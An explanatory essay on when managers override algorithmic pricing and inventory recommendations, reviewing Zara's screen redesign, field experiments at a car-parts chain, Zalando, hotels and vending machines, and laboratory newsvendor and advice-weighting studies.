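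Three further checks help to narrow things down. New countries kept joining the data, and their managers might have been keener on the software from the start. When Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used only countries that already had it, and only the sales just before and just after the second change, the estimate was still 9.1 or 9.2 points. They also pretended that a third change had taken place in summer 2013. If managers always followed more advice in summer, or if franchises were steadily catching up with own stores, this imaginary change should have had an effect too. The estimate was about −1.4 points and not significant. (Franchises had more or less caught up by then, though, so this is weaker evidence against a gradual process that had run its course.)

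In the other check, franchise adherence rose by only 3.9 points relative to the comparison group, a much smaller but still statistically significant effect. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared each franchise country with a *synthetic control* instead of with all own-store countries. This control is a weighted average of own-store countries, with weights chosen so that it resembled the franchise country in adherence, experience, number of shops, income and population before the change.

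Neither figure is obviously right. Synthetic controls are supposed to match the treated countries closely beforehand, but these don't. Average franchise adherence in winter 2010 was lower than adherence in every own-store country, so no weighted average of those countries could match it. The matching may also push the estimate down, because it favours own-store countries with unusually low adherence. In some of them, adherence was probably low only temporarily and would have risen anyway, which would hide some of the franchises' improvement.

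Something therefore probably raised franchise adherence in summer 2012, and the timing suggests it was the new screen. The size of the effect is much less certain, because using another reasonable comparison group cuts the estimate by more than half.

### Did the worst overriders improve the most?

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also ranked the managers by adherence before each change, divided them into four equal groups and estimated that change's effect on the franchises in each group. They conclude that the second change had a larger effect on managers who had followed the fewest recommendations. The table gives the estimates in percentage points. The last column comes from the check that used only the sales on either side of the second change.

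| Adherence before the change | First change | Second change | Second change, two sales only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +5.3 (not significant) | +15.3 | +15.4 |
| Second quarter | −1.5 (not significant) | +5.5 | +2.3 (not significant) |
| Third quarter | +1.0 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +11.6 |
| Highest quarter | −16.1 | −4.7 | −12.6 |

A pattern like the one in the second-change column can appear even when nothing has changed, because of *regression to the mean*, so it isn't enough to show that the screen helped the managers who needed it most. A manager's adherence in one sale depends partly on her habits and partly on chance, such as whether that season's recommendations happened to suit her. The managers with the lowest adherence in any sale will include many who had unusually bad luck. Their luck will probably be more ordinary next time, so their adherence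 will tend to rise. Adherence among the managers at the top will tend to fall for the same reason.

As another invented example, suppose that 20 managers would each follow half of the recommendations in the long run. In one sale, ten of them happen to follow 40% and the other ten 60%. In the next sale, both groups will follow 50% on average. Anyone who had ranked the managers by the first sale would report that the bottom half improved by 10 points and the top half got worse by 10, even though no manager had become more or less inclined to follow the recommendations.

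The comparison with own stores doesn't remove this problem, because the regressions compare each quarter of franchises with own-store managers as a whole. Comparing each quarter with own-store managers whose adherence was equally low or high would have removed it, since those managers would have had similar luck.

There are signs that some of this happened at Zara. Adherence fell in the highest quarter, and it is hard to see why last year's Y would make a cooperative manager less cooperative. Adherence in that quarter also fell by 16.1 points after the first change, which had no significant effect on average. But the fall was only 3.2 points in the two sales on either side of the change, so chance in a single sale may not fully explain it.

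The estimates for the highest quarter are shaky. The ranking combined franchise and own-store managers, and franchises started out so much lower that probably only a handful reached the top. An average over so few countries can vary widely by chance, and standard errors calculated from so few tend to be too small. The estimate for the third quarter is also unstable. It changes from no effect to 11.6 points when the other sales are left out.

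The 15-point rise among the lowest quarter of managers may well be partly real, since it is large and appears in both versions, and those managers had the most room to improve. A fairer test would rank managers by their adherence in winter 2010 and then measure how it changed between winter 2011 and summer 2012. The effects of bad luck in winter 2010 would mostly have worn off by winter 2011, so the recovery from it would not be mistaken for improvement.

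Regression to the mean threatens the average effect much less, because rises at the bottom and falls at the top largely cancel out. It can still make two groups converge if one started out low partly by chance. *Difference in differences* (2023), a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, considers a version of the method that subtracts only a fraction of each group's earlier result, and one contributor expects that fraction to be between 0 and 1 partly for this reason. Adherence at franchises began about 13.6 points below adherence at Zara's own stores. If only 80% of such a gap normally persisted, it would shrink by 2.7 points without any new screen. But franchises had low adherence in three consecutive sales, and chance has little effect on averages over more than 20 countries, so regression to the mean probably explains little of the result.

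### A reminder, or a number that finally made sense

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca consider it "safe to rule out" that the new screen raised adherence merely by reminding franchise managers that the software existed. If a reminder were enough, they argue, the first change should have raised adherence, and it did not. They see no particular reason why a second reminder would have worked when the first had failed.

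This is a good argument against the simplest kind of reminder, but it doesn't quite rule it out. The estimate for the first change is consistent with a small effect. Zara may also have introduced the two changes differently. If it announced the second more prominently, or sent someone to explain it to the franchises, managers would have received a stronger reminder. The published account doesn't describe how Zara introduced either change.

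Their explanation is that managers couldn't make sense of Y without something to compare it with. They cite research on numeracy suggesting that people may not use a number in a decision until they can set it against a reference point. This fits the order of events, since Y alone had no clear effect and the rise came once last year's figure appeared beside it.

Last year's figure may also have worked as a target. A manager who sees 35 next to 38 learns that her result is poor, but she may also worry about finishing below last year, especially since managers' pay depended on revenue. She could then turn to the software because she wants to do better, without understanding Y any better. This distinction may not matter much to a firm designing a screen, but it matters more to anyone using the Zara case as evidence that clearer information leads people to take advice.

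Some of the rise may also be a late effect of the first change. By summer 2012, franchise managers had already seen Y through two sales. That summer's sale was also the first in which a manager could have compared her Y with the same season's figure from her old screen, if she had written it down.

Zara never showed last year's figure without the current Y, which would have made little sense. The estimate for the second change is therefore the effect of adding a comparison for managers who already had the metric. An earlier experiment found that the effects of two screen features depended on each other. Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2009), in *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, gave users two kinds of feedback from a decision support system. The two together brought users' understanding of the problem closer to the system's model, while either kind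 alone had little effect. The experiment measured understanding rather than adherence, so the parallel with Zara is loose.

### What happened to revenue

Zara wanted higher adherence because it expected it to raise revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca plot each country's adherence against its final Y in winter 2010 and winter 2013. In the later sale, adherence was higher and differed less between countries, and Y was higher overall. They don't publish the values of Y, which Zara kept confidential. In the abstract they write that the two changes "helped increase adherence and overall revenue", but in the conclusion they call the results on the changes "only preliminary in nature".

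The second description is closer to the evidence, particularly for revenue. The plots compare two sales three years apart, with different clothes and economic conditions, and the number of countries in the data grew from 56 to 84 between them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report no difference-in-differences estimate for Y, so there is no comparison of the change in revenue in franchises with the change in own stores.

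A rough calculation suggests that any gain would have been hard to see. Caro and Gallien found that the software raised Y by about 2.9 points in the trial. If that was the effect of going from no adherence to full adherence, and every point of adherence had the same effect, then a 9.5-point rise in adherence would add about 0.3 points to Y. The real figure could be two or three times higher, because managers using the old process must sometimes have chosen the recommended price on their own. Even then, the gain would be less than one point, well below the 2.3-point lead that some Irish product groups had in 2007 without the software.

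More adherence would raise revenue only if most of the overrides that disappeared were mistakes. The drop in unrecommended markdowns is encouraging, given the results of the trial, but managers may have based some of those markdowns on private information. If a manager stopped making both the sensible markdowns and the foolish ones, the change would still look like an improvement in the data.

Managers may also have been less fixated on stock than the case for the new screen assumes. In her doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Social and Behavioral Aspects of Apparel Supply Chains*, Saez de Tejada Cuenca fitted several models to prices that managers had set before the software arrived. A model in which managers care about revenue but are averse to losses explained those prices 11% better than one in which they only maximize revenue, and several times better than one in which they only minimize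 stock. She calls these results preliminary, and they rest on a very small dataset. If they hold up, many of the old prices came from managers who were already trying to earn revenue, which makes it harder to assume that their later overrides were errors.

The software could estimate what each abandoned override would have earned, but only from its own demand forecasts. A more convincing test would randomly split products into two groups, let managers override the advice in one and enforce it in the other, and compare the revenue.

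## Field studies of whether managers' overrides pay

An American car-parts retailer and Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, have both run randomised tests of their managers' overrides, which Zara never did. The car-parts buyers rejected more than half of the software's recommendations, while Zalando's managers changed about 7% of its prices. At both firms some kinds of override raised profit and others reduced it, and one could not tell from the adherence rate which kind was more common.

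### Slow-selling car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied the buyers who decide which parts a car-parts chain's stores should stock. This is difficult, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), because each car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and stock in this trade turns over only about once a year. Customers need their cars, so if a part isn't on the shelf they go elsewhere. The chain's software used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to forecast demand for each part in each store. It flagged weak sellers for removal, and the buyers kept more than half of them.

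The retailer then ran a randomised trial for 12 months. When buyers wanted to keep a flagged part, the retailer removed it anyway from a randomly chosen 15% or so of the stores concerned and kept it in the rest. George Mason University says the trial covered more than 30,000 products, but the retailer randomised only the 4,400 or so that the software had flagged in at least 30 stores. The retailer kept each of these parts in some stores and removed it from others, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether the buyers had picked popular parts.

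Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. For parts that were new to the market, however, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University. The overall result was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline, and buyers did worse than the software on those. The contrast between new and older parts is the firmer finding because it holds in all the robustness checks, while the overall loss is not significant at the usual 5% level in several of them.

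The likely reason for the exception is that new parts have no sales history, so the software had little to base a forecast on, but the buyers could learn about demand from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts from a dealer, who orders them from manufacturers such as Bosch. Those manufacturers therefore see demand for a new part long before an independent retailer does. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers constantly discuss this demand.

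This is a good example of private information, but the trial doesn't show that the buyers' information produced the 23%. The software may have judged new parts so poorly that keeping all of them would have gained as much. The retailer could test this by also keeping, in a few randomly chosen stores, some new parts that the buyers had agreed to drop. If those parts did as well as the ones the buyers had insisted on keeping, the buyers' selection added nothing, and the retailer could exempt all new parts from the removal list. If they did worse, the retailer would need the buyers to choose which new parts to keep.

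### Discounts at Zalando

Zalando's software sets prices that take effect unless somebody intervenes, whereas a manager at Zara had to confirm or change every recommended price. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zalando's software works. Each week, it forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts, from 0% to 70%, then picks the discounts that should bring in the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Zalando also restricts the software with guardrails, such as a limit on how far a price may move in a week.

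Category managers, each responsible for a small part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, make the interventions. They can deepen a discount but not reduce it, and each proposal applies in every country. Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products, looking only at the overall discount level.

Products whose prices managers changed accounted for about 15% of Zalando's revenue but only 7% of its profit, so they earned roughly half the usual margin. This doesn't prove the discounts were mistakes, because managers may have chosen products that were already doing poorly. Only an experiment can separate the effect of the discounts from the effect of those existing problems.

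### Predicting which discounts will lose money

Zalando was wary of blocking all its managers' decisions, so it began with a pilot on the discounts it expected to do worst. Huelden and colleagues identified these by using the company's demand forecasts to compare the expected profit margins at the manager's price and the software's price.

As an invented example, suppose a coat costs Zalando €50. The software has set a price of €90 in Germany and €70 in Poland, and a category manager proposes €70 everywhere. The forecast for Germany is 20 coats at €90 or 30 coats at €70:

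- profit at the software's price: 20 × (€90 − €50) = €800
- profit at the manager's price: 30 × (€70 − €50) = €600

The manager's price is expected to earn €200 less in Germany, so this override would rank low there. In Poland it changes nothing.

An override can rank well even though the software has already used the same forecasts to choose its price, because the software must also stay within the guardrails. If a 50% discount has the best forecast but the guardrails limit the software to 30% this week, a manager who sets 50% will rank above the software. Huelden and colleagues believe this explains much of the difference between good and bad overrides.

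The ranking can identify overrides that are bad on average, but it will misjudge some that rest on private information. For example, a manager who has noticed that a style is going out of fashion may be right to cut its price sharply, but a forecast that doesn't include this knowledge will make her discount look like a blunder.

### What happened when Zalando blocked overrides

In both of Zalando's experiments, Huelden and colleagues sorted products into groups of close substitutes and randomly chose groups in which the company would block every proposed discount covered by the experiment. Using whole groups reduced the risk that shoppers would switch from a product whose discount was blocked to a similar discounted one, which would have exaggerated the difference in sales. In the pilot, the category managers didn't know that an experiment was under way.

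The table gives the estimated effects of blocking.

| | Pilot | Larger experiment, products with overrides | Larger experiment, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | about 32,900 | a small part of the range | about 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days | 13 days |
| Overrides blocked | half with the worst predictions | all | all |
| Price | about +30% | about +14% | −0.3% |
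| Units sold | −65% | −39% | −5.5% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −3.7% (not significant) |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (not significant) | −3.6% (not significant) |

The pilot's 237% increase is less impressive than it looks because profit started low. With the managers' discounts, one half of these products made a loss, probably the half with the worse predictions. When profit starts near zero, even a small gain in money can be a large percentage increase. For example, by the formula Huelden and colleagues use, a group of products that goes from losing €100 to earning €137 also shows a rise of 237%.

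The larger experiment covered Zalando's whole range, and blocking every override didn't raise profit. The "no significant effect" reported in the abstract doesn't rule out an effect. For products with overrides, the data are compatible with anything from a 29% fall in profit to a 4% rise, so if anything the managers' discounts were helping. A simpler comparison puts the fall at 30%, but the products in the blocked groups were already less profitable before the experiment, so the first, smaller estimate is more trustworthy.

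When Zalando blocked the half of overrides with the higher predicted quality, profit on those products fell by 32%. When it blocked the other half, profit rose by about 10%, though this wasn't statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues conclude that a firm should block only the overrides predicted to be poor.

That is sensible advice, but the two experiments give very different estimates of how much it would be worth. Blocking overrides raised profit by 237% in the pilot, but by only 10% for the worse half of overrides in the larger experiment, the group that corresponds to the pilot's whole sample. Huelden and colleagues attribute the smaller gain's lack of significance to low statistical power. Low power can't fully explain the gap between the experiments, because even the top of the plausible range in the larger one is a gain of only 30%. The managers' discounts were also shallower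 in the larger experiment, and the pilot's low starting profit inflates its percentages. The prediction does seem to separate better overrides from worse ones, but a firm that copied the method shouldn't expect to triple its profit on the products concerned.

Both experiments were also very short for a fashion business, with published results ending after about two weeks. Blocking discounts kept prices up but left many more clothes in the warehouse. Some of those clothes will have sold later at a good price, while others may have needed an even deeper discount at the end of the season. As in the earlier shirt example, which price was better can depend on what happens to the leftovers. A firm that wants to grow or needs the space might also object to losing 38% of its revenue on these products for no clear gain in profit.

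The experiments do document one weakness of Zalando's managers, their use of uniform discounts across countries. When the company blocked the overrides, prices for the same product began to vary more between countries. A manager responsible for tens of thousands of products can hardly choose a separate price for each country, so the software has an advantage even over a manager who knows more about fashion. This is also a workload problem, although neither experiment varied how much work the managers had.

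### Hotel managers who left prices alone

At Zara and Zalando, the typical override was a markdown that the software hadn't recommended. Managers can also override by doing nothing. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) analysed nearly 6 million daily records from nine hotels, covering about 14 months. The hotels were mostly in resorts, had around 50 rooms each and belonged to families who spent a small part of their working week on pricing. An independent company recommended a price for every room and arrival date. The manager could accept recommendations with a single click, go to another screen to type in a different price, or do nothing, which left the old price in place.

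In the records that Garcia and colleagues mainly use, managers copied the recommendation in 84% of the price changes they made, but they seldom changed prices. The company revised its recommendation for each room and date about once a week, while managers revised the price about once a month. Even when the recommended price had moved by more than 10%, the chance that a manager would change the price on a given day was only a little over one in ten.

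An adherence rate that counts only active decisions therefore misses most of what these managers did. The same is true of ordering. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on software that tells store managers when and how much to order, found that they kept postponing recommended orders and rushed to place orders that the software had not recommended. Inertia can also occur without software. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* found that pharmacy managers took two months to begin using their new authority over prices.

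### Why an adviser might exaggerate

Garcia and colleagues argue that the hotel managers' inertia gives the company that advises them a reason to exaggerate the price changes it recommends. The company and the hotel both benefit from higher hotel profits, but only the manager has to spend time and attention on a price change, so the company would like prices to change more often than the manager would. Managers are more likely to act on a large recommended change than on a small one, so the company can get more prices changed by recommending larger changes than its data support.

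In their model, the best price change for a room is the sum of three amounts:

best price change = *x* + *y* + *z*

The algorithm gets *x* from its data. The manager can find *y* by briefly paying attention to the room, for instance by remembering that the chef is on leave. Finding *z* takes harder thought. After seeing the recommendation, she decides whether to pay attention. If she does, she learns *y* and can either copy the recommended price or work out *z* and set her own. The estimated effort of finding *z* is about ten times that of finding *y*.

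The model also assumes that lost profit grows with the square of the pricing error. Suppose a 10% increase is best according to the company's data, and no other information matters that day. If the manager leaves the price alone, the loss is 10² = 100 units. If the company recommends 12% and she copies it, the loss is only 2² = 4 units. Exaggerating is worthwhile if it prompts her to act often enough, but only up to a point well below 20%, because copying a 20% recommendation would lose the same 100 units as leaving the price alone.

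For all nine hotels together, Garcia and colleagues estimate that the company multiplied its intended price changes by about 1.2. The estimates for individual hotels imply factors between 1.08 and 1.67.

The main evidence comes from the prices that managers typed in themselves. These moved by an average of 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation, as if the managers expected the changes to be exaggerated by a factor of 1.39. But managers usually type in a price when they know something that contradicts the recommendation, which also pulls their price away from it. Allowing for this reduces the estimated factor to 1.2.

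Nobody has observed the exaggeration directly. Garcia and colleagues had no access to the algorithm, so they infer its behaviour by assuming that managers recognise the exaggeration and discount it by the right amount. A simpler explanation is that the managers may have averaged their own forecast with the algorithm's, as people did in the study by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong. They would then move only part of the way towards the recommendation even if it were not exaggerated. Garcia and colleagues got similar factors when they dropped the requirement that the company choose the most profitable amount of exaggeration, but that check still assumes that managers interpret the recommendations correctly.

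Strategic shading is a plausible explanation of the hotel data, but it still needs direct evidence. It also matters for measuring adherence. If an adviser recommends 12% when 10% is best, a manager who sets 10% is overriding the advice and pricing correctly. A firm that pressed her to follow every recommendation would make her prices worse, although the adviser might stop exaggerating once managers followed everything, because exaggeration would no longer serve a purpose.

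### What the hotels lost by waiting

Garcia and colleagues used the model to estimate how much profit the hotels lost by not setting the best possible prices. Their baseline was the loss under a manager who never changes a price. The actual managers, who saw the algorithm's recommendations, avoided only about 1% to 3% of that loss. Letting the algorithm set every price would have avoided between 4% and 36% of it. These percentages are shares of the loss from mispricing, so a hotel that avoided 36% of it would not earn 36% more.

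About 80% of the gain from automation would come from changing prices more often, about 10% from ending the exaggeration, and the remaining 10% from processing information without effort.

The algorithm would outperform the managers even though they could know much more than it does. By the model's estimates, the algorithm's data account for only 4% to 36% of the variation in the best price, depending on the hotel. Managers could discover the rest, but they seldom find it worth the effort. Private information is a reason to keep a person in charge only if she will use it, and these managers mostly didn't.

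These figures come from fitting a model to company records, and no hotel in the study let the algorithm set its prices. The nine hotels may also be unusual, since Garcia and colleagues chose hotels that had long experience of the system and no neighbouring hotel advised by the same company. Fear of annoying guests could also explain why managers rarely changed prices, but it wouldn't explain why typing in a price appears to be so much more costly than copying one, since guests can't tell which the manager did.

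The hotels could combine the two arrangements by letting recommended prices take effect by default and having managers step in for particular dates, as at Zalando. Nobody has tested this at these hotels, but it would capture most of the benefit of frequent changes while still letting managers act on news like that about the chef.

### Refusing advice that makes more work

The effort of carrying out a recommendation also seems to have mattered in a field experiment with a Japanese vending-machine business. HKUST (2023), a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes an algorithm that chose which drinks to stock in each machine in an area around Tokyo. Each week it used the sales to update its estimates and chose again. In simulations, this raised revenue.

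The workers who filled the machines had a financial incentive to increase sales but were still unwilling to follow the advice. They said the main reason was the extra work (HKUST, 2022). A price can be changed with a click, but changing the assortment presumably means carrying different drinks to the machine and rearranging its contents. Refusing may have been reasonable for the workers even if the advice was good for the company.

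Workers may sometimes have had a commercial reason to refuse as well. The algorithm was designed to try some drinks partly to learn whether they sell, and a worker whose pay depends on this month's sales gains little from an experiment that doesn't raise sales until next month. The revenue gain was only simulated, so it is hard to know how much the company lost when workers refused.

In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi found that workers became more willing to follow the algorithm's advice once it incorporated their own forecasts. This could mean that people trust a system more when they have contributed to it. Adherence could also rise without any increase in trust, because advice based partly on a worker's forecast will be closer to what she would have done anyway. The result is still useful to a firm if the workers' forecasts contain real information. If they don't,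 incorporating them makes the advice worse, even though workers follow it more often.

Removing managers' discretion altogether can hurt a firm's performance. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm drew up analysts' lists of cases. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists, apparently because managers had used their discretion to match cases with analysts better than the algorithm did. The agency separately added suggested completion dates to some cases at random. These dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, nearly as much as having managers assign the cases, and at much lower cost.

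### Which overrides paid

Overrides tended to improve results where the software had little relevant data or where the firm had restricted it. The car-parts software had no sales history for new parts, and Zalando's guardrails prevented some discounts that its own forecasts supported. It is not clear that managers needed private information to do better in either case. A retailer could exempt new parts from removal, and Zalando could relax a guardrail whenever the forecast strongly supported a discount. Good overrides may therefore be most useful for showing where the software needs fixing, and fewer would be needed once it was fixed.

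The clearest losses came when managers replaced a detailed calculation with something cruder. Zalando's managers used the same discount in every country, and the hotels' managers used last month's price. They probably had good reason to, since neither a category manager nor a hotelier has time to work out thousands of prices. But software can do this easily, so a person has the least to add to these decisions. Zara's old rule of cutting prices to clear stock seems similar.

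Zara could have tried Zalando's way of sorting overrides with little new software, because its system already recalculated expected revenue whenever a manager entered a different price. It could have ranked overrides by how much revenue each was expected to lose. A sensible trial would block a random selection of the worst-ranked overrides and allow the rest. Zara would need to be somewhat cautious about the ranking for slow-selling clothes, because its software used one price elasticity for a whole product group.

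## Laboratory experiments on how advice is displayed

Zara changed every manager's screen at the same time and never found out which of the remaining overrides were mistakes. Laboratory experiments avoid both problems, but most of their participants are students or people recruited online, who have far less at stake than a manager running shops.

### Ordering before demand is known

Many experiments on stock decisions use the *newsvendor problem*, in which a newspaper seller must decide how many papers to buy before she knows how many people will want one. She loses money on leftovers if she buys too many and misses profit from lost sales if she buys too few. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, point out that fashion retailers often have the same problem, because they must order well before the season and cannot order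 again.

The order with the highest expected profit depends on how the two costs compare:

probability that demand will not exceed the best order = profit per sale ÷ (profit per sale + loss per leftover)

Schweitzer and Cachon asked 34 MBA students to order imaginary "wodgets", which sold for 12 francs and were worthless if left over. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. When a wodget cost 3 francs, each sale earned 9 francs and each leftover lost 3, so the best order was 225, enough to cover demand 75% of the time (9 ÷ 12). When a wodget cost 9 francs, each sale earned 3 francs and each leftover lost 9, so the best order was 75, enough to cover demand 25% of the time (3 ÷ 12).

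On average, the students ordered 177 cheap wodgets when they should have ordered 225, and 134 expensive ones when they should have ordered 75. Both averages lie between the best order and the average demand of 150. The mistake cost only about 5% of the expected profit on cheap wodgets, but 61% on expensive ones. Average orders hardly changed from round to round, although the students saw the actual demand and their profit each time. In a second experiment, Schweitzer and Cachon tested 44 students who had learned the formula in a course, and these students made the same kind of mistake. A later project with university students reproduced the finding in full, according to the University of Texas at Dallas' report on the project.

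Before each decision, the students could request a table or graph of the probabilities of different profits for any order they were considering, but having this information available on request was not enough.

Schweitzer and Cachon found two explanations that fit these orders. People may start from average demand and not move far enough away from it, or they may dislike finding out afterward that they ordered more or less than customers wanted. A simple dislike of leftovers cannot explain the orders, because it would have made the students order too few wodgets in both cases.

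Much more practice may help people place better orders. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes research by Deck in which people saw hundreds of outcomes in quick succession, and their orders moved closer to the best ones. Zara managers get far less of this practice, because they see the final results of only two sales a year.

### When leftovers stand out

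Schweitzer and Cachon varied how profitable the wodgets were, not how the screen presented them. Ho, Lim and Cui's theory in *Reference Dependence in Multilocation Newsvendor Models* helps predict what a different presentation might do. They propose that leftovers and lost sales both hurt people psychologically, beyond the money lost, and that leftovers hurt more. They tested the theory with participants who had substantial financial incentives.

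In simplified form, each dislike acts like an extra cost:

probability that demand will not exceed the chosen order = (profit per sale + dislike of a lost sale) ÷ (profit per sale + dislike of a lost sale + loss per leftover + dislike of a leftover)

Suppose someone ordering wodgets dislikes a lost sale and a leftover equally, as if each cost another 6 francs. Now suppose a new screen displays unsold stock in large red figures, and this doubles her dislike of leftovers to 12 francs. Her orders would change like this:

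| | Best order | Old screen | Screen that emphasises leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap wodgets (cost 3 francs) | 225 | 188 | 150 |
| Expensive wodgets (cost 9 francs) | 75 | 113 | 90 |

The red figures reduce both orders, which makes her order for cheap wodgets worse and her order for expensive wodgets better. Whether the new screen helps therefore depends on what she sells. Zara's stock figures could have had a similar effect, helping where the software set prices too high and hurting where its prices were right.

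The theory doesn't explain the students' behaviour very well. The formula reproduces their average orders only if they disliked each leftover as much as losing about 14 francs and each lost sale as much as losing about 16. Both amounts are higher than the full price of a wodget, and lost sales would have to bother students more than leftovers. It seems more likely that many students started from 150.

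Real managers also order too little of profitable products. Schweitzer and Cachon cite a study by Fisher and Raman at a fashion manufacturer, where managers ordered less than an algorithm recommended and the algorithm's approach raised profits by about 60%. Fashion usually has high margins, so managers would order too little whether they strongly disliked having unsold stock or were drawn towards ordering the average demand.

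Schultz, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Framing in Inventory Decisions*, tried to correct such low orders by framing alone. People often avoid risk when a choice is presented as gains but accept more risk when the same choice is presented as losses. Large orders are riskier than small ones, so a loss frame should lead people to order more of a profitable product. They found this reversal only when participants answered a single question, and not in four other versions or an exploratory experiment, all of which asked several questions.

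A framing effect that fades over repeated decisions may do little to improve a manager's pricing, since a Zara manager may have 200 prices to set. But it can still do lasting damage. In two experiments, Tokar, Aloysius and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Framing Effects in Inventory Control Decisions*, found that stock levels and performance could continue to differ even after the effect on order sizes had faded. This is presumably because goods ordered while the frame still had an effect remained in stock. Education and professional experience did not remove these effects. An experiment could therefore overstate how long a frame influences people if it measures only their first decision, or miss the damage from early decisions if it measures only later ones.

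### Demand information behind a click

The pharmacy study combines a real firm with an experiment on how advice is displayed. A large Chinese pharmacy chain originally let some store managers set their own prices because, as Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024) explains, a manager might be expected to know local customers and competitors better than anyone else.

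*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that the managers tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive, and that their stores lost significant sales and revenue. The effect was particularly strong among less experienced managers and in stores with little competition. Managers without competitors nearby may have assumed that their customers had nowhere else to go, but customers could still buy less or choose a cheaper drug.

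The field result shows that managers' price rises reduced revenue, but this doesn't necessarily mean they reduced profit. For example, a pharmacy that buys a drug for €70 a pack and sells 100 packs at €100 has revenue of €10,000 and a profit of €3,000. If it raises the price to €110 and sells only 85 packs, revenue falls to €9,350 but profit rises to €3,400.

The field experiment changed who set the prices but kept the managers' display the same. To study the display, Wang and her co-authors asked laboratory participants to set prices using a demand function, which gives expected sales at each price. One group saw it directly on the screen, while the other had to click to view it. Both groups tended to raise prices, but the group that had to click raised them more.

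A click takes almost no effort, so the result suggests that information can lose some influence merely by being slightly out of the way. The newsvendor students were in much the same position, since they could see the probabilities of different profits only by asking. Some participants may never have clicked, while others may have looked at the demand information but given it too little weight. The difference matters to designers because requiring a click would help only the people who would not otherwise have looked.

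Direct display reduced the price rises but did not eliminate them. In follow-up experiments, repeated decisions with immediate feedback also seemed to reduce the bias, which fits the experienced managers' better results in the field. When participants could choose which products on a list to reprice, they concentrated on the expensive ones, as the store managers had done. A high price may attract attention just as a large pile of stock does, even if other prices need changing more.

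This experiment measured price changes rather than how often people followed a recommendation, so it is evidence that prominent demand information can improve decisions, but not that it increases adherence. At Zara, the software's revenue forecast was on the screen from the beginning, so a failure to click cannot explain why some managers ignored it.

### Averaging when an adjustment would be better

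A manager may understand the firm's goal perfectly and still combine the software's forecast with her own in the wrong way. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call the usual mistake *naïve advice weighting*. People act as if they were using this formula:

final forecast = *w* × algorithm's forecast + (1 − *w*) × own forecast

Here *w* is the weight a person gives the algorithm. Using the formula is fine, but it is a mistake to keep *w* the same for every product, regardless of whether the person knows something the algorithm doesn't use.

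Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 shirts, a manager forecasts 60, and she gives both equal weight, so *w* is 0.5. Her final forecast is 80. Consider two reasons why her own forecast might be so low:

1. She knows that roadworks will close the street and cost the shop 40 sales. The software's data don't include the roadworks, so the right forecast is 60. Hers is 20 too high.
2. She is worried about last week's poor sales, which the software has already taken into account. Her worry adds nothing, so the right forecast is 100. Hers is 20 too low.

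She followed the software too closely in the first case and not closely enough in the second. If she gave its advice more weight, say 0.9, her forecast would be 96, which is 36 too high in the first case and 4 too low in the second. If both cases are equally common, her average error is 20 at any constant weight. Persuading her to follow more advice will only replace one kind of error with the other, unless the firm also helps her tell the cases apart.

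Balakrishnan and colleagues asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products while viewing the algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give those predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In a second experiment, showing participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this *feature transparency*. The display did not have to explain how the algorithm combined the inputs. A plain list might help because the manager in the example would find last week's sales on it but not the roadworks, so she would know which of her reasons for lowering the forecast the algorithm had not already considered.

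Without such a list, she can easily count the same evidence twice. For example, last week's poor sales may already have lowered the software's forecast from 140 to 100, and she may then subtract another 40 for the same reason. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this problem as *correlation neglect*, treating overlapping sources of information as if they were independent. In their model, the benefit of a recommendation depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows, so an accurate recommendation can be of little use to someone who has seen the same data.

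A third experiment tried to stop people from averaging at all. It encouraged participants to start from the algorithm's prediction and use only their private information to decide how far to move from it:

final forecast = algorithm's forecast + effect of what only the person knows

This gives 60 in the roadworks case and 100 in the other, both of which are right. It reduced prediction error by 34%.

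These reductions of 25% and 34% are about as large as one could hope for, because eliminating a habit that raises error by 20% to 61% would reduce error by 17% to 38%. However, the two figures come from separate experiments, so the difference between them may not be a good measure of what the instruction adds to the list of inputs.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a mathematical reason for asking people only about their private information. People's judgements contain random error. Someone who forecasts total sales can misjudge ordinary demand as well as the effect of roadworks. Asking only how much to adjust the forecast for the roadworks avoids errors about ordinary demand. Under the model's assumptions, the narrower question therefore leads to more accurate predictions.

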